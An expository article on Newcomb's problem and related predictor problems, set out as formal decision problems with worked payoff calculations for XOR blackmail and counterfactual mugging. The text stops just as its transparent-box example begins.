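# Optimal policies in Newcomb-like problems, where a predictor shapes the outcomes

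## Newcomb's problem and the idea of choosing a policy

A Newcombian problem is a decision problem in which a predictor forecasts how the agent will decide and acts on that forecast before the agent acts. The agent's way of deciding therefore affects the outcome through both the actions it leads to and the forecast. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, the first and best-known case, which philosophers have argued over in print since 1969. Much of that argument is about what it is rational to do, but part of the subject is calculating, from an exact description of the problem, which way of deciding has the best results on average.

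In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing".

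| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor fills the box before the agent starts to deliberate, and nobody can change the contents afterwards, so deliberating cannot affect them. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode and has no reputation to build for a later one.

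William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party he later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". Some details have since changed. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, which makes no difference to the structure.

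The puzzle reached a wider public in July 1973 through the Mathematical Games column of *Scientific American*, and readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters. In 1974 the columnist, Martin Gardner, printed Nozick's response to them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the other 22 writers held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both and 31.2% chose one. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick's paper, still finds no consensus.

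### Two arguments and two theories

The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance. One action dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Here the million is either in the opaque box or not. In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the agent doesn't need to know which column applies.

The case for taking one box rests on expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright calculate it for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. An agent who takes one box has a 0.9 chance of $1,000,000, which is worth $900,000 on average. An agent who takes both has a 0.1 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.9 chance of $1,000, which is worth $101,000 on average. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing averages 1,000,000p dollars and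 two-boxing averages 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p dollars. One-boxing therefore has the higher average whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this threshold for themselves.

The two-boxer fully expects to go home with $1,000, and still holds that taking both boxes is the better choice, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not put anything in the other box. Nozick rejected the idea that the two-boxer is trying to outwit the predictor.

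Neither principle is reliable in every case. Dominance fails when the action helps to bring about the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. An obvious repair is to allow dominance only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the action. In Newcomb's problem, a full box is much more likely given one-boxing, so the repair would favour one-boxing.

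Nozick considered that repair and gave it up because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would enjoy academic life a little more than professional baseball, but becoming a scholar would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to lower his chance of an early death, since his choice of career is a sign of who his father was and has no influence on it. On this view, a decision should use the probability of an outcome given an act only when the act influences the outcome, rather than merely correlating with it.

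Two theories grew out of the disagreement. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on taking that action. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences, counting only what the action causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference in formulas, with A for the action and U for the payoff. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among cases in which the agent does a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention set the action to a and left everything not causally downstream of it unchanged.

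EDT uses the sums above, so it recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Setting the action does not change q, because the predictor has already acted. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any q, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. On this standard reading, CDT recommends both boxes even against a predictor that never errs.

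### From actions to policies

Some of the letter writers said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box, though a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. A good predictor would also forecast the last-minute switch, so the agent's resolutions and intentions affect the forecast only to the extent that the agent acts on them.

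It is useful to analyze these problems in terms of the agent's policy, a rule that fixes an action for every sequence of observations the agent might meet. In the original problem the agent learns nothing new before choosing, so there are only two policies, "take one box" and "take both", and choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action, but the distinction matters once the agent makes even one observation before choosing.

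Suppose that after the predictor has either put a million in the opaque box or left it empty, a lamp lights up red or green with equal chance. The agent sees the colour and then takes one box or both. With two colours and two actions, there are four policies. Suppose also that the predictor never errs and puts the million in the box if and only if the agent's policy is to take one box *on red*. It applies this rule before the lamp lights up, so the rule also holds when the light is green.

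| Policy | Payoff if red | Payoff if green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box on red, one box on green | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box on red, both on green | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,500 |
| Both on red, one box on green | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |
| Both on red, both on green | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second policy is the best. An agent who sees green and takes both boxes receives either $1,001,000 or $1,000, depending on what the agent would have done on red, a colour that never came up. A list of actions on green and their payoffs cannot express this dependence. Only the whole policy has a definite average payoff.

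The agent also cannot build the best policy by picking the dominant action for each colour separately. Whether the lamp is red or green, once the boxes are on the table, taking both brings $1,000 more than taking one. An agent who follows dominance at each colour therefore ends up with the last policy in the table and receives $1,000, although another policy averages just over $1 million.

Comparing whole policies means taking what philosophers call the ex ante point of view, which judges them from before any observation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, moment before the decision problem began. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have wanted to commit to one-boxing. This is true even if the predictor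 is right only 75% of the time, because one-boxing then earns $750,000 on average and two-boxing earns $251,000.

A commitment made at "some earlier moment" may still come too late. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that makes its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth. A commitment at age twenty can't causally affect that forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing even then. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using an evidential notion of ex ante optimality, which lets the prediction vary with the policy however the two are connected. The calculation of optimal policies needs the same convention. It treats the predictor's response as part of what comes with a policy, not as something already fixed when policies are compared.

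A defender of two-boxing can accept every number in such a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but irrational to one-box when the choice arrives. Whether this view is tenable is a question about rational choice, and the answer does not change the calculated payoffs of the policies.

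### Loss, and the comparison of policies

The mathematical treatment usually replaces payoffs by losses. A loss is a number from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and the conversion is

loss = (best payoff − actual payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

In the lamp example the best payoff is $1,001,000 and the worst is $0. Receiving $1,000,000 is then a loss of about 0.001, and receiving $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. The four policies, in the order of the table, have expected losses of roughly 0.0010, 0.0005, 0.9995 and 0.9990. The policy with the highest average payoff has the lowest expected loss, and this is no accident of the example. Because the formula only subtracts the payoff from a constant and divides by another positive constant, averaging can come before or after it with the same result:

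expected loss = (best payoff − expected payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

The best and worst payoffs are the same for every policy, so expected loss falls in proportion as expected payoff rises, and the policy that maximises expected payoff also minimises expected loss. Choosing different end points changes the losses but not the ranking of policies. For instance, with an infallible predictor in the original problem, only $1,000,000 and $1,000 can occur, and it is natural to give them losses of 0 and 1.

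The analysis so far assumes, as Neal does explicitly, that differences in how much the agent values the outcomes are proportional to differences in money. Neal calls this assumption a convenience, since one could adjust the sums on offer to give the right ratios for an agent who values the second half-million dollars less than the first. Equivalently, one can put that agent's utilities into the formula in place of the dollars. One of these adjustments is necessary for such an agent, because average dollars and average utility may rank two risky policies differently.

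To find the best policy, we first fix one policy and work out how the predictor responds to it. The policy and the response, together with any remaining chance, such as the colour of a lamp or an error by the predictor, give a probability to each outcome. An outcome is one complete sequence of what the agent does and observes, including the money at the end. These probabilities make up the policy's outcome distribution. The policy's expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. We repeat this for every policy, working out the predictor's response again each time. The optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is called the optimal loss.

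This method lets the predictor respond afresh to each policy, so the contents of the box depend on the policy. The dominance argument instead compares two actions with the contents held constant. Against an infallible predictor in the original problem, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, each with probability 1. The other two outcomes in the payoff table, $1,001,000 and $0, have probability zero under either policy, so they do not affect the comparison.

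## Writing a problem down so that its optimal policy is defined

To compare policies in this way, the problem's description must specify how the predictor responds to every policy, including policies the agent never adopts. Researchers in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents with incomplete models of the world, define such problems using a number H, a map ν and a loss function L.

A Newcombian problem with horizon H consists of a map ν and a loss function. The horizon is the number of times the agent acts in one episode. Each time, the agent takes an action from a finite set A and then makes an observation from a finite set O. A policy π gives an action for every sequence of fewer than H observations, including the empty sequence. The map ν takes a policy and the observations so far and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The loss function assigns a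 number from 0 to 1 to every outcome, which is a sequence of H actions and H observations.

This definition has no symbol for the predictor, whose forecast and response to that forecast matter only through the probabilities in ν. Because ν takes the whole policy as an input, the next observation can depend on what the agent would have done after observations that did not occur.

### The outcome distribution and the optimal loss

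Write ν(o | π, o₀…oₖ₋₁) for the probability that the next observation is o when the policy is π and the observations so far are o₀ to oₖ₋₁. An episode under π starts with the action a₀ that π gives for the empty sequence. Then ν supplies the observation o₀, π responds to o₀ with an action a₁, and so on until the agent has acted H times. The probability of a complete outcome h = a₀o₀…aₕ₋₁oₕ₋₁, where the last index stands for H − 1, is the product of the probabilities of its observations:

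P(h | π) = ν(o₀ | π) × ν(o₁ | π, o₀) × … × ν(oₕ₋₁ | π, o₀…oₕ₋₂).

This holds if every action in h is the one that π gives at that point. Otherwise, P(h | π) is 0. The actions contribute no factors because the policy determines them. The probabilities P(h | π) over all h are the outcome distribution of π.

The expected loss of π is the sum of P(h | π) × L(h) over all outcomes h. If several policies tie for the lowest expected loss, each is optimal, but there is still only one optimal loss.

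At least one optimal policy exists because the number of policies is finite, but that number can be so large that finding an optimal policy by listing them all is hard. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 7 observation sequences of length less than 3, so a problem with horizon 3 has 2⁷ = 128 policies. With horizon 5, there are 31 sequences of length less than 5, which gives 2³¹ policies, or more than two billion.

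The lamp problem from the previous section has horizon 2. The agent has nothing to decide before the lamp lights up, so its first action is a placeholder. The first observation is red or green, each with probability 1/2 under every policy, and the second is the amount of money received. Under the policy "one box on red, both on green", ν gives $1,000,000 with certainty after red and $1,001,000 with certainty after green. The product formula therefore gives probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to each of these two outcomes and 0 to all others. The loss is 1/1001 after red and 0 after green, so the expected loss is 1/2002, which is optimal and matches the figure of about 0.0005 found earlier.

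### Ordinary environments as a special case

Standard models of learning and planning assume that an agent's surroundings react to what it does. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines an environment as a function μ that takes the history of actions and observations, together with the current action, and returns a distribution over the next observation. Any such environment yields a ν. We only need to fill in the actions that the policy would have taken:

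ν(o | π, o₀…oₖ₋₁) = μ(o | a₀o₀…aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁aₖ), where each aⱼ is the action that π gives after o₀…oⱼ₋₁.

Here the policy affects the next observation only through the actions taken so far, including the current one. Conversely, suppose ν gives the same distribution over the next observation to any two policies that take the same actions along a sequence of observations. Then we can define μ for any history as the distribution ν gives to any policy that would have taken the actions in that history.

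The lamp problem fails this test. If an agent sees green and takes both boxes, it receives one of two amounts, depending on what it would have done on red, so its payoff is not a function of its actions and observations alone.

Some well-known theories of ideal agents exclude from the start any problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. AIXI, an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, interacts with an environment whose response depends on past data and on AIXI's decisions so far. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, points out that the environment's output in this framework cannot depend on AIXI's policy.

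The restriction makes planning much easier. In an ordinary environment, what the agent would do on one branch has no effect on another, so it can work out the best action at a late stage and then reason backwards. The usual tool is the Bellman optimality equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the best available action and the value of the situations that follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that the equation no longer holds once the environment may respond to the policy.

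They also note that the best policy may then depend on how likely each starting point is. Suppose that a policy of taking both boxes on red earns the agent an extra $1,000 when the lamp is red but, because of the predictor's response, costs it $3,000 when the lamp is green. Taking one box on red is then better only if green comes up more than a quarter of the time. In an ordinary environment, the agent could choose its action on red without knowing how common red is.

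### Newcomb's problem and a machine with two buttons

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has horizon 1. The agent chooses between "one box" and "both boxes", then observes how much money it has received. There are two policies, which we can call π₁ (take one box) and π₂ (take both). The map ν gives $1,000,000 with probability 1 for π₁ and $1,000 with probability 1 for π₂. Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. The expected losses are then

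- π₁: 1 × 0 = 0
- π₂: 1 × 1 = 1.

The optimal policy is π₁ and the optimal loss is 0. We do not need a loss for $1,001,000 or for $0, since the agent cannot receive either amount.

The ν just given also describes an ordinary environment with no predictor, a machine with two buttons. The button marked "one box" pays $1,000,000 and the button marked "both boxes" pays $1,000, so the better choice is clearly "one box".

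When an agent makes only one choice, sees nothing beforehand and cannot randomise, each action belongs to exactly one policy, so a response to the policy has the same probabilities as a response to the action. Bell and colleagues make the same point about the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They say that it can be modelled as a regular Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Writers on the subject still usually treat Newcomb's problem as the standard case of an environment that responds to a policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists it alongside self-driving cars whose style other drivers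 anticipate, as a setting in which others respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions.

CDT relies on a causal fact that ν leaves out. It evaluates taking both boxes with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, so if the predictor has forecast one-boxing, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. This payoff does not appear in ν, because ν never pairs the forecast for one policy with an action that the policy does not take. For the button machine, CDT recommends the $1,000,000 button, since pressing a button causes the payment. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes. The two problems have the same ν and the same losses, so no method that uses only ν and L can agree with CDT in both.

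A two-boxer can fairly object that treating the two problems alike leaves out the feature that matters. Calculating the optimal policy doesn't answer this objection, because the calculation requires only the distribution of results that goes with each policy, which is the same in both problems.

### Which policies the agent may use

The definition above allows only policies that fix a single action at each point. In an ordinary environment with finitely many actions and observations, this restriction does not worsen the best achievable result. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* includes a proof that such an environment always has an optimal policy, even over an infinite horizon, and that at least one optimal policy does not randomise.

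With a predictor, allowing only deterministic policies can change which policies are optimal. Hoang describes a problem with n opaque boxes, of which the agent may choose one. A predictor computes how probable each choice is and puts a prize worth 1 in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. In Hoang's version, these probabilities are the agent's own estimates of what it will choose, but we can use the probabilities of a randomised policy instead. When n is at least 2, an agent with a deterministic policy always finds its box empty, because it chooses that box with probability 1 and the prize goes elsewhere. An agent that chooses uniformly wins with probability 1/n. No policy does better, since the prize is always in a box that the agent chooses with probability at most 1/n. Deterministic policies therefore all tie at zero, and choosing uniformly is optimal if we also allow randomised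 policies.

If the agent randomises, its policy and observations no longer determine its actions. ν must then take the actions as an input too, and the outcome distribution needs an extra factor for the probability of each action.

Allowing randomised policies also removes the guarantee that an optimal policy exists, because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the agent's probability p of one-boxing is greater than 1/2. An agent with p above 1/2 averages 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This average rises as p falls towards 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty. The agent can therefore get as close as it likes to an average of $1,000,500 without reaching it, so there is no optimal policy. Changing the rule to "at least 1/2" makes p = 1/2 optimal.

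Bell and colleagues avoid the difficulty by working mainly with problems in which the response changes continuously with the policy. Every such problem has an optimal policy, because the set of policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. They consider continuity realistic. A predictor with an agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it, but it can estimate them by running the code several times. If the predictor runs the agent once and fills the box when that run takes one box, the chance of a full box is p, the agent's probability of taking one box, and doesn't jump at 1/2. The agent then averages 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is highest at p = 1.

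### What counts as an observation

In the description of a problem, the policy can respond to observations, and the loss can depend on them. An agent that cannot see the lamp has only two policies, because it must do the same thing on red and on green. Its best policy is to take one box, which yields $1,000,000. Under the same predictor's rule, an agent that can see the lamp can get an average of $1,000,500.

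Because the loss is a function of actions and observations only, anything the agent cares about must appear among them. In Newcomb's problem, recording the money as the last observation is enough. The agent receives this observation after its last action, so no policy can respond to it. If we instead made the contents of the opaque box an observation before the choice, the agent would have information it doesn't have in the original problem. There would be four policies instead of two, and we would have to specify what the predictor does for each.

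### Whether the correlation runs through the policy

The most disputed choice is what ν should contain when something in the world merely correlates with the agent's behaviour. Philosophers often discuss this using the smoking lesion, a case in which some people are born with a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent enjoys smoking and wants to avoid cancer. The case has the same structure as Nozick's example of the scholar's son, in which a choice of career is a sign of an inherited disease.

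Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Then half of smokers get cancer, compared with about 6% of non-smokers. Let smoking be worth $1,000 to the agent and let cancer cost it $1,000,000.

If the agent's policy has no connection with the lesion, ν gives cancer a probability of 20% under both policies. Smoking then averages −$199,000 and abstaining −$200,000, so smoking is optimal. If we instead copy the population figures into ν, smoking averages −$499,000 and abstaining about −$59,000, so abstaining is optimal. Both versions are valid Newcombian problems, and the definition doesn't determine which of them represents the story.

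ν must specify the probability of cancer for an agent with a given policy. The population figures don't give this probability if the lesion affects smoking through a craving that people act on without much thought. An agent that calculates an optimal policy and follows it may abstain with the lesion or smoke without it. An agent that already knows how strong its craving is may learn nothing more about the lesion from its own policy. On this reading, the 20% model is the right one, perhaps with a different figure once the agent takes its craving into account. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor tracks the result of the agent's reasoning, so the forecast changes with the policy.

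Timing and biology alone do not determine whether ν should let a forecast vary with the policy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that works from DNA at birth, so its evidence is as old as the lesion. If it still correctly forecasts what agents will do after they have thought the problem through, ν has to let the forecast vary with the policy. If it succeeds only because most people follow inherited inclinations, its accuracy may not extend to an agent that reasons its way to a policy.

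Newcomb's problem itself has a similar ambiguity. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in *The Lesson of Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) that the expected-utility argument and the dominance argument assume different probabilistic relationships between the choice and the prediction. Suppose first that the predictor is right 90% of the time whatever the agent does. The million is then in the box with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both, so one-boxing is optimal. Now suppose instead that the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing 90% of the time. The predictor is still right 90% of the time if the agent takes one box, but only 10% of the time if it takes both. The million is in the box with probability 0.9 either way, so two-boxing is optimal by exactly $1,000.

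Both descriptions fit a record in which agents took one box and the predictor was right nine times out of ten. They differ over what would happen under a policy the record does not cover. A record of many people who took one box and many who took both, with the predictor right about each group, rules out complete independence. It still does not show whether the correlation seen in other people extends to this agent's policy, which is the question the lesion raises. In Newcombian problems as defined here, a predictor responds to the agent's policy, which amounts to stipulating that the correlation does extend to it.

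### How much the predictor knows

Hoang derives the strength of the connection from what the agent believes about the predictor's information. His agent, Alice, has one part that forms beliefs and another that decides. The first part is uncertain what the second will do, so it gives one-boxing a probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The predictor, Omega, starts from the same prior probabilities and has all of Alice's data, and possibly more. It computes its own probability ω that she will take one box, then tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability ω.

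Alice doesn't know ω. Since Omega reasons as she would with more data, her average estimate of ω must equal p. Let σ² be the variance of ω as she sees it, which measures how far she expects Omega's estimate to lie from hers. Taking one box is evidence that ω was high, and taking both is evidence that it was low. Hoang calculates the following probabilities that the opaque box is full:

- if Alice takes one box: p + σ²/p
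- if Alice takes both boxes: p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). With R dollars in a full opaque box and r dollars in the other, the expected payoff conditional on one-boxing is at least as high as that conditional on two-boxing if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

For the usual sums, r/R is 0.001. Suppose Alice gives one-boxing a probability of 50% and thinks Omega's estimate is equally likely to be 48% or 52%. The right-hand side is then 0.0004/0.25 = 0.0016, so she does better on average by taking one box. If the two possible estimates are instead 49% and 51%, the right-hand side is 0.0004, and taking both is better. One-boxing can therefore be better even when Omega's extra knowledge is very slight. Omega's chance of matching her choice is 50.08% in the first case and 50.02% in the second, on either side of the 50.05% threshold that Gardner's correspondents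 found.

If Alice believes that Omega has exactly the same data as she does, σ² is 0 and she should take both boxes for any finite R and positive r. As Omega gains data, σ² stays the same or grows. If Alice is sure that Omega is almost certain which choice she will make, the right-hand side is close to 1. For any R greater than r, one-boxing is better once Omega is certain enough.

These results assume that Omega's data include everything Alice knows and that the two share a prior. Hoang considers the case in which each has data the other lacks the most realistic, but he leaves it open. The results also don't match ν, because Alice's conditional probabilities depend on p, her own estimate of what she will do, and ν does not include such an estimate. If she works through the argument and becomes surer of her choice, p and σ² change, and so do the probabilities we would have to enter in ν.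 Hoang's theorem is best read as a way of estimating those probabilities from a given state of belief.

### Other formal descriptions

Bell and colleagues use what they call a Newcomblike decision process, a Markov decision process in which both the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. They mainly study what agents learn in such a process. The other parties need not respond rationally to the policy, so some of these processes do not fit well into game theory.

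Cooper and colleagues, who study whether beliefs about being inside a simulation can reconcile CDT with ex ante optimality, represent the connection with a separate dependence function, F. Their problems contain "dependants", parts of the world such as a predictor or a twin whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. F turns the agent's policy into a policy for each dependant. For a predictor that is 75% accurate, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing and F(p) is the probability of a full box. F can also be nonlinear, as in their example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's twin is less decisive than she is. When the agent cooperates with probability p, the twin cooperates with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, which is 1/6 if the agent is sure to defect, 1/2 if she is evenly split and 5/6 if she is sure to cooperate.

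| | Newcombian problem | Newcomblike decision process | Dependence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What depends on the policy | Probabilities of the next observation | Next state and reward | Policies of the dependants |
| What the agent's policy can respond to | All observations so far | Current state | Nothing: the same probabilities apply in every state |
| Randomising allowed | No, in the basic definition | Yes | Yes |

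The descriptions also differ in how much of the information needed by CDT they include. Cooper and colleagues do not attach observations to states, and they note that their definition therefore may not contain enough information to determine what plain CDT would recommend. A Newcomblike decision process includes more, because it specifies a reward for every combination of action and policy, even when the policy never takes that action.

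In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues write down, the opaque box adds 10 units of reward when it is full, and taking both boxes adds 5. The box is full with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. With the policy held fixed, one-boxing has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so two-boxing is ahead by 5 under every policy. The expected reward of the policy itself is

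p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent is certain to take one box. The same description thus contains the comparison that two-boxers make, between actions under a fixed policy, and the comparison between policies that determines the optimum.

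## Finding the optimal policy when the predictor is perfect

A perfect predictor always forecasts correctly what the agent would do, so each policy leads to exactly one forecast, and the rules of the problem determine how the predictor responds to it. An agent that doesn't randomise can therefore find the optimal policy by listing the policies, working out each one's outcome distribution, and choosing the one with the lowest average loss. During the episode, it only has to look up the action that this policy gives for what it has observed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this way of choosing "policy selection", and calls decision theories that use it "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before it updates its beliefs on any observation.

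### Listing the policies

The list of policies grows with the number of possible observations as well as with the horizon. Two actions, two observations and horizon 3 gave 128 policies. Adding a third observation raises the number of decision points (observation sequences for which a policy must give an action) from 7 to 13, so the number of policies rises to 2¹³ = 8,192.

In most problems, many of these policies differ only in ways that have no effect. Suppose that, whatever the rest of the policy is, switching the action at some decision point never changes the probability of an observation or the loss of an outcome that can occur. Then policies that differ only at that point have the same expected loss, so we need to consider only one of them. This applies to placeholder actions, such as the one the agent takes before the lamp lights up in the earlier example, and to actions after a sequence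 that cannot occur under any policy.

The three problems worked out below each have two actions, five possible observations and horizon 2, so each has six decision points and 64 policies. Merging leaves two policies in XOR blackmail, two in counterfactual mugging and four in the problem with a transparent box.

### XOR blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for its honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

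- She has no termites and would pay.
- She has termites and would not pay.

She learns this rule from the letter. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In *termite dilemma*, a short note on the problem, Yudkowsky objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail, since the predictor did not put the termites there.

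Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Her policy does not affect this chance. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, how often people get termites does not depend on their willingness to pay someone who sends such letters. After merging, the two policies are to pay when she receives the letter and to refuse.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average | Expected loss |
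|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$10,990 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$10,000 | 0.01 |

Here $0 has a loss of 0 and −$1,000,000 has a loss of 1, so −$1,000 has a loss of 0.001. Refusing is optimal because its expected loss is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, while the expected loss of paying is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099.

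Termites cost the homeowner $10,000 on average under either policy. A policy of paying adds an average of $990, because she hands over $1,000 in the 99% of cases in which her house is sound. For any chance t of termites, paying costs 1,000(1 − t) dollars more on average than refusing, so refusing is better unless termites are certain.

A common mistake is to condition on an observation before choosing the policy. Suppose the homeowner starts her analysis when she opens the letter. Among people who receive it, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites, so paying seems to cost $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000. These figures are correct averages for people who have received the letter, but someone who would pay gets it 99% of the time, and someone who would refuse gets it 1% of the time. The comparison therefore leaves out the 1% of cases in which the payer has termites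 and no letter, and the 99% in which the refuser has neither termites nor a letter.

The mistake can cost much more than $990. Soares and Fallenstein describe an earlier version in which an artificial agent trades stocks and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code sends a message under the same kind of rule and asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average.

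### Counterfactual mugging

The optimal policy in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* is to hand the money over, whereas in XOR blackmail it is to keep it. A perfect predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (In Nesov's version, the request follows tails.) The agent has nothing to decide after tails, so merging again leaves two policies.

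| Policy | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Average | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 | about 0.990 |

The best payoff is $10,000 and the worst is −$100, so receiving nothing has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. A policy of paying has a loss of 1 after heads and 0 after tails. Its average loss of 0.5 is lower than 0.990, so paying is optimal.

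Nesov adds two details that make paying seem pointless, but neither changes the table. First, the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it has had no chance to sign a contract binding it to pay. This makes no difference because Omega's response depends on what the agent would do, regardless of what leads the agent to do it. Second, the agent will never meet Omega again, but the table already covers only one episode.

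The result depends on where the description of the problem begins. The table begins before the coin lands. If it began after the coin had landed heads, there would be no tails column, and refusing would be optimal because it yields $0, while paying yields −$100.

Readers of Nesov's post evaluated the policy from an even earlier point, before the agent knows whether it will meet Omega or a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega averages 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and a policy of refusing averages 10,000p dollars. Paying is optimal only if p is below about 33%.

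The readers disagreed about which p to use. Some argued that an agent facing Omega has strong evidence that Omega exists and almost none for No-mega, so p should be close to zero. Others replied that an updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy using the probabilities it had before seeing any such evidence. Enumeration can't settle this, because the optimal policy depends on the probabilities the agent starts with, and whoever states the problem has to choose them.

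### A transparent box

The third problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the idea to the writer Gary Drescher.

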